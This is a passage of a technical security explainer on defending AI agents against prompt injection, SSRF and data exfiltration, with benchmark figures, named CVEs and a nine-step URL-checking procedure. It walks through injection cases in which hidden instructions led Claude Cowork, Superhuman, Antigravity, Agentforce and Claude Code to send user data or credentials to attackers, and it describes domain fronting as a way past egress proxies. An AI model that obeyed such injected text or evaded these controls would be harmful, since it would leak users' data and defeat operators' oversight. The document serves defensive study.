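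Agents routinely encounter new instructions as they work, because they learn to use an API by reading its documentation and follow links from one page to the next. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares this to a browser that loads new code while a page is open. The browser can restrict what the code does without blocking all of it. The paper proposes treating an agent's new instructions the same way, but finds that agents have no dependable equivalent of the browser's restrictions.

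A customer who asks the assistant to follow the rebooking page can give the page some of their own authority, but nobody else's. The page may therefore lead the assistant to open the carrier's rebooking form, but not another customer's order. The orders API can enforce this limit without interpreting any text.

Suppose a customer asks an assistant to follow the instructions on a delivery carrier's page, and the page asks for the customer's address and phone number. A real carrier needs these details to rebook a delivery, but a thief with a convincing copy of the page would ask for them too. Separating instructions from data doesn't help here, because the customer asked the assistant to follow the page's instructions in either case. The assistant needs to determine who runs the site and whether the customer would agree to give them these details.

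A model that never obeyed outside text could still be misled by it. If a tracking page gives a false reference number, the assistant may use that number in its next tool call while following only the customer's instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes this point about tool arguments and concludes that separation alone is unlikely to solve the whole problem.

### Training models to rank instructions

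Model developers partly address this problem by training models to rank instructions by source. OpenAI researchers led by Eric Wallace proposed this approach, called the instruction hierarchy, in 2024. In OpenAI's current version, system messages come first, then the application developer's messages, then the user's, then tool results. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the rule in terms of the set of all possible responses. Each role's instructions, applied from the top down, narrow the set to the responses they allow. If a role's instructions would leave no response, the model ignores them. For example, if the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model should refuse.

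Taken literally, this rule means the model ignores a lower-ranking instruction only when it conflicts with a higher-ranking one. That leaves a gap for requests the model initiates. If a customer asks for a summary of a page, and the page contains an instruction to fetch a second page, that instruction doesn't conflict with any explicit instruction from the customer. Kariyappa and Suh close the gap by counting it as a conflict when an action goes beyond what the higher-ranking parties authorised. The model then has to judge what the user's request implicitly allowed, which is much harder than comparing two explicit instructions.

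Guo and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks in which a high-ranking message sets a rule and a second model writes lower-ranking messages to break it. A short program checks whether the rule held. After training, the model's score on a fixed internal test of prompt injection rose from 44% to 100%. They also paid 127 people to attack the models, with bounties for success. The attackers could revise their attacks after each failure, and they succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. The rate fell to 7.1% when the model also checked its own answers for violations. The tasks were things like keeping a PIN secret, so these rates don't measure injection through web pages, but they do show that people who can keep trying sometimes succeed.

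The training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Guo and colleagues included tasks where refusing counts as failure. Without those tasks, the model's score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness on safety tests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, compared 32 model configurations in July 2026. On average, the models kept to the system message against a conflicting user in 84.6% of cases. They kept to the user's task against instructions in a tool's result in 69.6%, and this is the figure that matters for a fetch tool. The range was enormous:

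| Model | System over user | User over tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |

A firm can't infer that a model will resist instructions in a web page because it follows the system message. Some of the training research also leaves out web content. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (October 2026), for example, trains on conflicts between system and user messages.

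Resistance also varied by kind of instruction. Models resisted 80.3% of attempts to extract information, but only 49.8% of attempts to change the format or language of an answer. For the support assistant, the formatting failures are mostly less serious, unless the injected text can get an image into the reply. A detailed warning about prompt injection in the system message raised average resistance from 63.4% to 76.2%. With the warning, Grok 4.20 rose from 31.0% to 88.9%, but Qwen 3 235B stayed at about 5%.

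Opus 4.6's perfect score is progress on a problem where many other models fail. But McCauley and colleagues built their scenarios from templates, and nobody adjusted an attack after seeing it fail, so the result doesn't show how the model would do against an attacker who adapts.

Ranking sources gets harder as their number grows. Zhang and colleagues gave models tasks with up to 12 levels of authority, with the level written next to each instruction and no attempt to deceive. Frontier models got only about 40% of the tasks right, although the marking was strict: a model had to satisfy every winning instruction in a task, and many tasks had a dozen or so. Changing only how the prompt expressed the levels also lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 by more than 8%, even though the order of authority stayed the same.

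Long conversations add to the difficulty. Kariyappa and Suh told Google's Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English, then had the user ask for French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time with one unrelated exchange in between, and never with eight. But when they asked it directly whether the user's message conflicted with an earlier instruction, it was almost always right. They found that a model can fail by missing the relevant instruction, by ranking two instructions wrongly, or by ranking them correctly in its reasoning and then writing the wrong answer. Each long web page an assistant reads puts more text between the firm's instructions and the model's next call.

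### What the comparison with SQL injection predicts

David C's December 2025 comparison of prompt injection with SQL injection helps interpret these numbers. If a model has no built-in distinction between commands and data, better training or delimiters around outside text should make attacks rarer without ending them. Results from tests with adaptive attackers have so far matched this expectation.

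Making failures rare doesn't remove the need to fix their root cause, because attackers look for the failures that remain. People accept many other risks once failures are rare enough, which would be reasonable here if failures happened at random. Willison argues that "in application security, 99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will find the remaining 1%. In Guo and colleagues' study, only about 0.4% of paid attackers' individual attempts against the trained model succeeded, but the attackers made 52 attempts per task on average and broke 11.7% of the tasks. The retailer's support form also allows repeated attempts, because it doesn't limit the number of tickets a person can send.

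David C also fears a wave of attacks like the one from SQL injection as companies build models into most applications. SQL injection has been around for nearly 30 years, and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites were already built around databases but few had protected themselves. Better defaults made the flaw rare only after a decade of breaches. David C advises putting most of the effort into safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, and not relying on filters for known attack phrases, since an attacker can always rephrase. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a bad use for a language model.

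The retailer should still choose a model that ranks instructions well, because fewer attacks will succeed. It should also record who could have written each input and who may read it, as long as ordinary code acts on those records. For example, the harness can block a ticket's links from being posted to Slack because a stranger wrote the ticket, regardless of how the model classifies the ticket's author.

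## Checking where a request will go

The harness can check where a URL leads without knowing who wrote it. Before the fetch tool connects, ordinary code can identify which machine would receive the request and block the request if that machine is on the retailer's private network. Web developers built this defence against SSRF long before chatbots, and most of it works unchanged when a language model writes the URL.

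*OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY* (2026), a post on a security blog, calls the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One the canonical case of SSRF exposing cloud credentials. An intruder sent requests through a misconfigured web application firewall, a filter in front of the bank's servers at AWS, and obtained temporary credentials from the metadata endpoint. The intruder used them to access files with personal data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada.

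OWASP gave SSRF its own entry in 2021, after a community survey ranked it first, and hoped to fold it into a larger category later. SecurityWeek's *Two New Web Application Risk Categories Added to OWASP Top 10* (2025) and CPO Magazine report that the 2025 edition puts it under Broken Access Control, the top category on the list. That category suits the flaw because a server that fetches an internal page for an outside user without checking whether the user may see it is what Hardy calls a confused deputy.

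### The procedure

Most of the steps below come from OWASP's 2021 entry and from *Security Best Practices*, the security guidance for the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

1. Accept an identifier instead of a URL wherever one would do. The assistant could supply a carrier's name and a tracking number, and the harness could build the address from them. The model then has no way to choose the destination.
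2. Parse the URL once, with a standard library, and use the parsed result from then on. If the check and the network client each parse the text, they may disagree about which part is the host name. The check then approves one machine and the client contacts another.
3. Allow only the schemes and ports that the tool needs. The scheme is the part before the colon, such as "https", and some schemes open files on the server's own disk. A tool that reads web pages can usually manage with HTTPS on its standard port. AWS's metadata endpoint uses plain HTTP, so this rule already excludes it.
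4. If the tool has a short list of proper destinations, refuse every host name that is not on it.
5. Look up the host name's numeric addresses in DNS. The name alone proves nothing, because the owner of a domain can point it at any address, including one on somebody else's private network.
6. Refuse the request if any of those addresses belongs to the machine itself, a private network or another reserved range.
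7. Connect to an address that passed the check, without looking the name up again.
8. If the site replies with a redirect, either stop or take the new URL through the procedure from step 2. A harmless public page can redirect to an internal one.
9. Limit what comes back. Even an error message can reveal which internal machines exist, so the caller should get the same short message for every refusal.

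Step 6 needs a list of ranges. These are the ones in the MCP guidance, where "10.0.0.0/8" means every address that begins with 10:

| Range | What is there |
|---|---|
| 127.0.0.0/8, ::1 | The machine itself (loopback) |
| 192.168.0.0/16, 172.16.0.0/12, 10.0.0.0/8, fc00::/7 | Private networks |
| 169.254.0.0/16, fe80::/10 | The local network link, including the metadata endpoints of AWS, Google and Azure |

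A company should add any other special addresses that its cloud provider documents. It should also add its own public addresses if services there trust requests from inside the company.

The same guidance advises developers not to write the address check themselves, because an address can be written in several notations and homemade parsers often miss some of them. The fetch tool mcp-fetch-server had a homemade check. In December 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) reported an SSRF flaw in the two functions meant to validate the tool's URLs and the addresses they resolve to. The entry rates the flaw's severity 9.2 out of 10 and lists no known exploitation. Version 1.2.0 fixes it. Some web frameworks now include a tested check. For example, Nette's *SSRF Protection* documents two ready-made PHP classes, one for URLs and one for IP addresses.

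### The gap between the check and the connection

Developers who have done steps 1 to 6 often leave out step 7 because the code looks complete without it. The harness looks up the name, finds a public address, approves it, and hands the URL to an ordinary web client, which looks up the name again. In an attack called DNS rebinding, the domain's owner changes the answer to a private address between the two lookups, and the client connects to that address without any code having checked it.

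The fix is to look up the hostname once, check the address, and have the client connect to that address. The client still needs the hostname to check the site's HTTPS certificate, so developers should use a library that accepts the address and hostname separately. Syed's IETF draft requires a server to validate the address when it connects, because checking when it parses the URL is too early.

MLflow, an open-source platform for building and running AI models and agents, shows what happens when the later steps are missing. MLflow can send webhooks, which are automatic messages to a URL that a user has chosen. In versions before 3.9.0 it did not check that URL at all, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-2393*. Its developers added SSRF protection in version 3.10.0, but MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), the public record of the flaw that remained, describes three gaps:

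- MLflow checked only the original URL and then followed redirects.
- It looked the host name up again when it connected.
- A function for testing webhooks returned the status and body of the response to the caller.

The test function also required no login. SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* reported in August 2026 that attackers began using the flaw within hours of it receiving a CVE number, the standard identifier for a public vulnerability. They targeted MLflow servers in the cloud and took credentials from the metadata service, much as the Capital One intruder had seven years earlier. On 19 August the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities under active attack and urged federal agencies to patch within two weeks. MLflow 3.15.0 closes the gaps.

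The attackers gave MLflow the URL directly, without using a language model. Their attacks are good evidence that SSRF is still useful to attackers and that a partial check doesn't stop people who want cloud credentials. The attacks don't show how often a model can be led to make such a request.

### Controls in the network

A check in the fetch tool covers only requests that go through that tool. Laravel, a web application framework, has an AI package that let chat users attach a file by giving its URL. In September, Barnes (2026) explained in *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes* that the server fetched that URL without validating it in version 1.0.0. A company could have had this second route into its network even if its own fetch tool validated every URL correctly. Barnes adds that the flaw had no CVE number yet, so some security scanners might have missed it.

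Network controls also cover the forgotten routes. OWASP recommends running whatever fetches remote pages in a separate network, with a firewall that blocks all internal traffic except what the application needs. The retailer could move its fetch tool to a separate machine that can reach the internet but has no route to the orders API, and have the harness call that API from another machine. A request from the fetch tool to the orders API would then fail even if it got past the URL check.

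OWASP also suggests logging every connection that the firewall accepts or blocks. A machine that only reads public web pages should very rarely attempt internal connections, so each blocked attempt is worth investigating.

The separate network can send all its traffic through an egress proxy, a program that makes outside requests for other programs. The MCP guidance names Smokescreen, which the payments company Stripe publishes. Such a proxy looks up the hostname, checks the IP address and opens the connection itself, which closes the DNS rebinding gap for every tool that uses it. When a site redirects, the tool has to send the new request through the proxy, which checks the new address too.

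An egress proxy works only if the firewall blocks direct connections, because otherwise a tool can bypass it. The proxy must also refuse requests to internal addresses. In Copilot Cowork's sandbox flaw, the service that fetched files for the sandbox accepted any URL a script gave it, and an egress proxy without rules would do so too.

### Hardening the metadata endpoint

AWS changed the metadata endpoint in November 2019, four months after Capital One disclosed its breach. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* first addresses misconfigured web application firewalls, the kind of flaw exploited in that breach, though it does not mention Capital One.

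In the original version, any program that could send an ordinary GET request to the endpoint received an answer. Browsers send GET requests to load pages, and most fetch tools send them too. In the new version, IMDSv2, a program must first send a PUT request, which browsers and websites seldom use, to receive a secret token. It must then include the token in a header, a labelled line sent with the request, each time it asks for metadata or credentials.

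Someone who controls only the URL of a GET request can't complete either step. AWS considered requiring only a fixed header, but found many SSRF flaws that let attackers add headers. Those attackers could look up the fixed header and send it. AWS analyzed real vulnerabilities and concluded that the two steps together protect the metadata from the "vast majority" of SSRF flaws.

IMDSv2 has two more protections against misconfigured machines. It does not issue a token if the request carries a header that proxies normally add when they forward traffic. It also sends the token in packets that expire after one hop, so the reply is discarded if the machine forwards it to another.

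IMDSv2 gives customers little protection while the old version is still on, since an attacker can use that one instead. When AWS introduced IMDSv2, it left both versions enabled by default and recommended that customers restrict their machines to the new one. It also provided a count of requests to the old version, so an administrator could wait for the count to reach zero before turning that version off. A machine that runs only the retailer's fetch tool probably has no use for AWS credentials, so the retailer can give it no role and disable its metadata endpoint altogether.

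How much IMDSv2 helps an AI system depends on the tool. A fetch tool that takes a URL and sends a GET request can't perform IMDSv2's token exchange. A more general tool that lets the model choose the request type and headers can. Code that the model writes and runs on the machine can too, as any legitimate program can. For those tools, the firm has to rely on blocking the address and removing the role.

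### Two tickets

Suppose the retailer has built all nine steps. It has a lookup by tracking number for its two regular carriers, and it runs the fetch tool on a separate machine for other links. Two tickets arrive with links. One link goes to the tracking page of a small courier the firm seldom uses. The other goes to a page that redirects to the metadata endpoint, on a website nobody at the firm has heard of.

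| Step | Courier's tracking page | Unknown page |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifier | No lookup exists for this courier, so the tool needs the URL | The same |
| 2–3. Parse, scheme and port | HTTPS on the standard port: allowed | The same |
| 4. Allowlist | None for general links | The same |
| 5–6. Resolve and check | Public address: allowed | Public address: allowed |
| 7. Connect | To the checked address | To the checked address |
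| 8. Redirect | To the courier's regional site, which passes steps 2 to 6 | To the metadata endpoint: refused for its scheme |
| 9. Return | Text of the page, up to a size limit | "The page could not be loaded" |

If the firm allowed plain HTTP, the second request would still fail at step 6, because the metadata endpoint's address is in a reserved range. The harness gives the model the same message as for a dead link and logs the real reason with the ticket's number. Even if both checks had a bug, the request would reach an endpoint that the firm has switched off.

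The unknown website still received one request, because its first page had a public address. The request was harmless only because its URL contained nothing private. Checking the address doesn't stop private data from leaking to public websites, so preventing those leaks requires other controls.

### What a model makes harder

Steps 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8 deal with a finished URL and work equally well whoever wrote it. They have to be in code, because a system message that forbids internal addresses is only part of the model's input, and other text in that input can override it. The other steps are harder to apply to an assistant that can browse.

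General browsing weakens step 4 most. A developer can list the three companies a payment page might need to contact, but a research assistant may have good reason to open any page on the web. The main check left is step 6, which is a denylist, a list of forbidden items with everything else allowed. OWASP warns developers against using denylists because attackers have tools for getting past them.

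The conflict is smaller than it looks, because most denylists that fail do so by searching the text of a URL for forbidden words or addresses, and the same destination can be written in many ways. Step 6 checks the numeric address after the lookup, when there is only one destination to check, and the standard ranges it compares against rarely change. It still misses an internal service on a public address that isn't on the list. The separate network protects better against an incomplete list, so it matters more for a browsing tool than for a payment page.

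An identifier is the safer choice in step 1, but the harness should still check one that a model writes. Google's MCP Toolbox lets AI agents query databases and web services. The developer fixes the service's address, and the agent may supply part of the path, the portion of a URL after the host name. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, reports that a crafted path could still make the service redirect the request elsewhere, and that the toolbox followed such redirects without checking the new address. The entry lists a "malicious data-driven prompt" as a possible source of the path, so an attacker would not need direct access to the toolbox. For the retailer's lookup, the harness should accept a tracking number only if it consists of letters and digits and has the right length. It should also apply step 8, even though the model never handles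 a URL.

Step 9 conflicts with the purpose of a fetch tool, which is to return the page's text. OWASP advises against sending raw responses to clients. A site that fetches a profile picture can follow this advice by checking that the result is an image and withholding anything else. For a fetch tool, the harness can cap the length, accept only web pages and plain text, and hide the details of errors. But if an internal page gets through the earlier steps, its text goes to the model, and the assistant may repeat it in a reply to the customer.

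### URLs from an MCP server

In an AI system, the URL may come from the model, from a page the model has read, or from a server that the application is trying to log in to. The MCP guidance on SSRF addresses the last of these.

An application that connects to an MCP server may first have to log in. The server replies with the address of a document that explains how, the application fetches the document, and the document contains more addresses for the application to contact. A malicious server can make any of these an internal address, which the application then requests before the model reads or writes anything. The request comes from the same machine as those the model initiates and can reach the same services.

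The guidance requires applications that run on servers to consider this risk and take suitable measures. It recommends, but does not require, HTTPS, blocked address ranges, checks on redirects and an egress proxy. It also warns that an attacker can cause harm without ever seeing the response, because part of the login exchange uses requests that can change data on an internal service. The servers that handle logins also face SSRF risk when they fetch documents describing an application, and the protocol's draft specification, also from Model Context Protocol, tells them to consider it.

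Several widely used packages fell short of this. Billieres, a security researcher, found that MCP's official Python and TypeScript libraries fetched the first login address without checking that it belonged to the server's own domain, which exposed any application built on them. In May 2026, Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41691* (2026) recorded that mcp-security, a community framework for Java's Spring AI, lacked the SSRF protections described in the MCP specification. Version 0.1.9 added them. In September, The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reported a related flaw in the Python library that let a malicious server redirect the login exchange and steal credentials. The fixes are in versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0.

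The guidance on SSRF does not cover a URL in an ordinary tool call, such as the one the support assistant's model writes for its fetch tool. A developer can apply the same technical steps there, but someone who follows the guidance literally could protect the login and leave the tool unprotected. Syed's draft covers tool calls and tells server developers to treat every argument as untrusted, but it has no official standing and carried an expiry date of 3 December 2026.

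### The same flaw in five unrelated servers

Syed Anas Mohiuddin, the independent researcher who signed that draft as Syed, has also been reporting SSRF flaws to MCP server owners. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists five organisations that had fixed one by October: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate DINUM, and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia. Mohiuddin said five US federal servers still had unresolved findings.

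The fix for the redirect flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox adds lists of allowed and blocked address ranges and protection against DNS rebinding. In JPMorgan's server for searching documentation, one of the two tools that fetched content checked domains against an allowlist, but the other fetched any URL it received. Weaviate now accepts only Google's own hosts in a setting for the address of a Google service. DINUM's server for France's open-data platform fetched URLs that others had supplied.

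In May, Mohiuddin argued that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no common code or owner would all produce it, a prediction Mohiuddin now considers confirmed. Other people's findings add some support. *From Azure SSRF to RSAC Stage* (Dumbris, 2026) recounts that Microsoft disclosed an SSRF flaw in its Azure MCP Server in March 2026, with a severity of 8.8. The draft also offers a plausible mechanism. The developer of a server assumes that the AI application has vetted the arguments of each call, while the application passes along whatever the model wrote, so neither checks the URL.

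The flaw appears to be common. According to CloudSEK, the company BlueRock Security scanned more than 7,000 MCP servers and judged 36.7% of them to be at risk of SSRF. In OWASP's data for its 2021 list, 2.72% of the applications tested had SSRF. The gap is large, but the two figures measure different things. Many MCP servers are built to fetch things, which most web applications rarely do on a user's behalf, and an automated scan may count servers that only look vulnerable.

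None of this shows that MCP causes the flaw, and JPMorgan's case counts against it. JPMorgan's server began as a copy of an AWS project that safely avoided fetching URLs supplied by the caller, and JPMorgan's own allowlisted tool used the same protocol as its unsafe one. MLflow's webhooks and Laravel's attachments had the same flaw without involving MCP. Akamai also found other old mistakes in three popular MCP servers, including SQL injection, missing authentication and exposed data. That pattern looks more like developers repeating familiar errors as they build new software quickly than a fault in the protocol. A fair test would also need to count the servers found to be sound, which Mohiuddin's list omits.

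Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* contains several binding security requirements, mostly about login tokens. The protocol makes it easy to publish a tool that takes a URL from a model, but it leaves checking where the request will go to the tool's developer, and many developers will forget to do it.

Dumbris concludes that every MCP deployment needs a gateway that inspects tool calls before they reach a server. A gateway could have blocked an obviously internal URL sent to JPMorgan's second tool. It would have helped less with Google's flaw, where the call contained only a path and the dangerous address appeared later, in a redirect. A company that installs other people's MCP servers gets more protection from an egress proxy between those servers and the network, where the final address is known.

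## Limiting which outside sites can be contacted

Address checks keep the fetch tool off the private network, but they allow requests to any public website, including an attacker's. The retailer also needs egress filtering, which limits the outside sites its machines can contact. Willison thinks the routes by which data can leave are generally the easiest part of a data leak to remove. A filter also works without determining why the model made a request.

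Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026. A researcher emailed an employee instructions to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. One step told the agent to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside server, and it did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the employee had pasted the instructions, the model had no obvious reason to treat them as coming from an outsider. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have worked, namely blocking the outbound request and restricting access to the credentials file.

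### Refusing by default

The retailer would first set its firewall to block every outbound connection from the fetch machine except those to an egress proxy. The proxy connects only to host names on a permitted list and logs each connection it refuses. The list also applies to any tool installed on the machine later.

The Claude Code sandbox does the same thing on a single computer. According to Anthropic's documentation, the operating system puts a boundary around the shell commands that the model runs. On Linux, each command runs in a separate network with no outside connection, and macOS by default blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. The proxy runs outside the sandbox and checks the host name of each connection. Programs that ignore the proxy, including most database drivers, can't connect.

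OpenClaw, the agent whose link previews leaked data, can also send its web traffic through an operator-supplied proxy, but it has no such block of its own. OpenClaw's *Network proxy* warns that raw network connections and other programs on the machine may bypass the proxy. If the operator turns this feature on without a valid proxy address, OpenClaw does not start its protected commands, which is safer than connecting directly.

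OpenClaw's documentation also advises operators to log the destination, the decision and the reason, but to leave out message bodies, cookies and login headers. Otherwise the log becomes a second copy of the secrets. For the retailer, a refusal means either that the list lacks a site the assistant needs or that something tried to send data out. The log of refusals won't reveal a leak through a permitted site because, as Anthropic notes, such a leak looks like a successful, authorised call.

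### What each kind of filter can see

A filter can check the IP address, the host name or the whole request. Almost all web traffic now uses HTTPS, which encrypts most of the information a filter could use.

| Filter | What it checks | What encryption hides from it | What it cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| By address | Numeric address of the destination | Everything in the request | Websites that share a server |
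| By host name | The name given when the connection opens | Path, parameters, headers and body | Customers of the same service |
| By full request | The request itself, after decrypting it | Nothing | A proper use and a misuse that look the same |

Filtering by IP address works well for blocking private ranges but poorly for allowing outside sites. Content delivery networks serve many unrelated websites from the same addresses, and large services change their addresses often.

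Most agent sandboxes filter by host name. The tool requests a connection to a named host through the proxy and encrypts everything it sends afterwards, so the proxy can't see which page or account the request is for. It also can't verify that the encrypted request is for the named host. In a technique called domain fronting, a program opens a connection using a permitted site's name but requests a different site inside the encrypted part. Anthropic warns that code in the Claude Code sandbox could use this to reach hosts that aren't permitted, and Docker describes the weakness as inherent to HTTPS proxying.

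The proxy has to decrypt traffic to filter by full request. The company installs the proxy's certificate on the machine, and the proxy reads each request before encrypting it again for the real destination. It can then check the path, the type of request and the account key. However, the proxy also has access to every password in the traffic it decrypts, and programs that don't accept its certificate stop working. The company can reduce both problems by decrypting only traffic to the few hosts where filtering by host name isn't enough.

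### Name lookups

A machine that can't open web connections may still leak data through the names it looks up in DNS, as AWS's code interpreter did. A proxy can cause the same leak if it looks up a name before checking it against the list, because the name reaches the attacker even if the proxy then refuses the connection. Claude Code's proxy checks the list first and looks up only the names that pass. Sandboxed commands can't make ordinary DNS lookups themselves because the sandbox blocks UDP, which DNS normally uses. The retailer can copy this by leaving the fetch machine without DNS and having the proxy do every lookup.

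OpenClaw's documentation advises against using lists of permitted host names unless the operator fully trusts the path that DNS lookups take. Someone who can falsify a DNS answer could point a permitted name to their own machine. With HTTPS, the tool's certificate check should catch the substitution, so this is mainly a reason to refuse plain HTTP.

### One host name, many customers

Even a filter that works perfectly can let data out, because a host name identifies a service, not which of its customers will receive the data.

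Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work on a user's own computer, runs code in a virtual machine that blocks most outside hosts but permits Anthropic's API, which the product needs to work. In January 2026, two days after Cowork's release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that hidden instructions in a document could make the agent upload a user's files through that API. The document supplied the attacker's API key, so the files went to the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent never asked for approval. PromptArmor adds that Johann Rehberger had already reported the same weakness in Claude's chat product, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it.

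Anthropic's proxy had checked the destination, which was on its list of permitted hosts. The company now regards each entry on such a list as a "capability grant", because permitting a host permits everything that anyone can do there, including uploads to other people's accounts. To fix the problem, it added a second proxy inside the virtual machine that decrypts traffic to the API and passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine. The check had to happen inside the machine because Anthropic's servers cannot tell Cowork's requests apart from other customers' requests.

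Superhuman, an email app with an AI assistant, had the same problem with a third-party service, Google Forms. Superhuman's content security policy, which lists the hosts the browser may load things from, allowed a host name that Google Docs and Google Forms share. A Google form can accept a submission through a URL alone. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* explains how an injected email led the assistant to write such a URL as an image in its answer. When the browser tried to load the image, it submitted the user's emails to the attacker's form. One answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails.

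PromptArmor reported this on a Friday night in December 2025. Superhuman turned off the vulnerable features the following Monday, released its first patch the next day and finished the later ones in January 2026. Tightening the image policy alone would not have been enough, because the assistant's web search could also open any URL. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes the same route through Google Forms in OpenAI's Codex. PromptArmor reported that flaw in April, three months after the Superhuman case became public, and OpenAI has since fixed it.

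The browser tool in Antigravity, Google's AI code editor, had an unsafe default list of allowed sites. It included Webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and see the requests sent to it. Developers use the site for testing, which may be why it was on the list. In November 2025, PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* showed that hidden text on a web page could lead the agent to send a user's credentials and code to such an address. PromptArmor reported no fix, and Google relied on a warning shown when users first open the editor. Willison, citing Rehberger, notes that Google's bug-reporting page listed leaks of this kind as known issues it was working to fix. Users can delete the Webhook.site entry, but PromptArmor had found three other leaks that didn't need the browser tool.

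An allowed domain can also become unsafe after it is listed. In 2025, researchers at Noma Security registered an expired domain that was still on the content security policy for Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. The domain cost about $5, according to The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025). The researchers placed instructions in a public form for sales enquiries, and when an employee asked the agent about the enquiry, it sent customer data to the domain in a request for an image. Salesforce regained control of the domain, and in September it began to block its agents from calling or writing URLs that were not on a trusted list. The new list covers more routes than the old policy did, but someone still has to notice when a listed domain changes owner.

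### A test for each entry

In all four cases, an outsider can register at the allowed destination, store what the assistant sends, and read it back. Any allowlist entry that permits this can be used to leak data, however reputable the company behind it. Registering includes buying the domain itself, and storing includes leaving a line in a log that the outsider can read.

Some sites that seem to be only for downloading fail the test. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) points out that agents need npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, to install software, but anyone with a free account can publish packages there. Injected text could therefore get an agent to publish private data. The same guide warns about wildcards, entries that permit every host name under a domain. A company that wants its agent to reach one storage folder on AWS may permit Amazon's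 entire cloud domain, where any AWS customer can set up a folder.

The support assistant might need these five sites:

| Site | Can an outsider register, store and read back? | What the retailer should do |
|---|---|---|
| A regular carrier's tracking pages | Probably not, if the host serves only tracking | Permit that host, but not the carrier's whole domain |
| Cloud storage for photos of damaged goods | Yes under a wildcard; no for the firm's own folder if its permissions are right | Permit the exact host name of the firm's folder |
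| Suppliers' manuals on Google Docs | Yes, through Google Forms among other routes | Copy the manuals to the firm's own server |
| An error-monitoring service | Yes, anyone can open an account and read the reports sent to it | Send error reports from another machine, or check the account key in the proxy |
| The model provider's API | Yes, as with Claude Cowork | Call it only from the harness's machine, with the firm's key |

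The carrier still sees every URL the assistant requests from it. The retailer already gives the carrier customers' addresses, so this is a much smaller worry than a leak to a stranger, but the carrier shouldn't receive fraud notes either.

The fetch tool's original purpose was to open links that customers choose. That use doesn't fit in the table because the sender of a hostile ticket may own the linked site. An allowlist works for the assistant's predictable requests. For other links, the retailer has to accept some refusals or add a different control, such as a rule about exact URLs.

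### What a strict list costs

Blocking everything is the safest setting, but according to Moltis' *Trusted Network Mode*, the documentation for another agent sandbox, it breaks any task that has to install packages, fetch data or call an API. A list of allowed sites breaks fewer tasks, but the retailer's customers still get no help with a small courier's tracking page until somebody adds that courier.

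Each blocked request creates pressure to widen the list, and adding a wildcard is the quickest way to stop the complaints. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that administrators had to list every outside domain their agents needed or risk disruption. Administrators under that pressure will tend to add too much. Official examples don't always help. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* uses the Google Docs host name as its sample entry, the same host through which emails leaked from Superhuman. The danger of this entry in Coworker depends on what the product does with a trusted URL, which an administrator should find out before copying it.

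Asking the user about each new site avoids some of this pressure, but OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) argues that strict lists lead to frequent warnings, which train people to click through without thinking. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of its permission prompts. Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness, but the company also observed that people paid less attention to each prompt as the number grew. A sandbox that let commands run freely inside fixed limits cut the number of prompts by 84%.

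Claude Code's auto mode tries to avoid both prompts and permanent entries. The model names the hosts a command needs, and a second model reviews the command and the hosts together. The permission ends when the command does, so the list of allowed hosts doesn't grow over time. The weakness is that the reviewer can be wrong. By Anthropic's count, auto mode lets through about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task. An administrator can lock the list so the reviewer can't add to it.

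The retailer shouldn't ask customers to approve new sites, since most can't tell whether a host name is safe and a hostile customer would approve a malicious one. The harness should refuse any site not on the approved list, and a member of staff should read the log every week or so and decide which sites to add.

### Defaults in 2026

Coding agents and sandboxes differ widely in the network access they allow by default. Moltis gives its sandboxes none. OpenAI's Codex CLI also allows none in the mode where the agent may edit a project's files, according to *Codex CLI Network Proxy*, an independent guide (Vaughan, 2026). However, a user can add a single line with an older Codex setting that opens the whole network, with no filtering by domain. GitHub's *Network Permissions* describes a default list of allowed domains for its automated workflows that covers only basic infrastructure.

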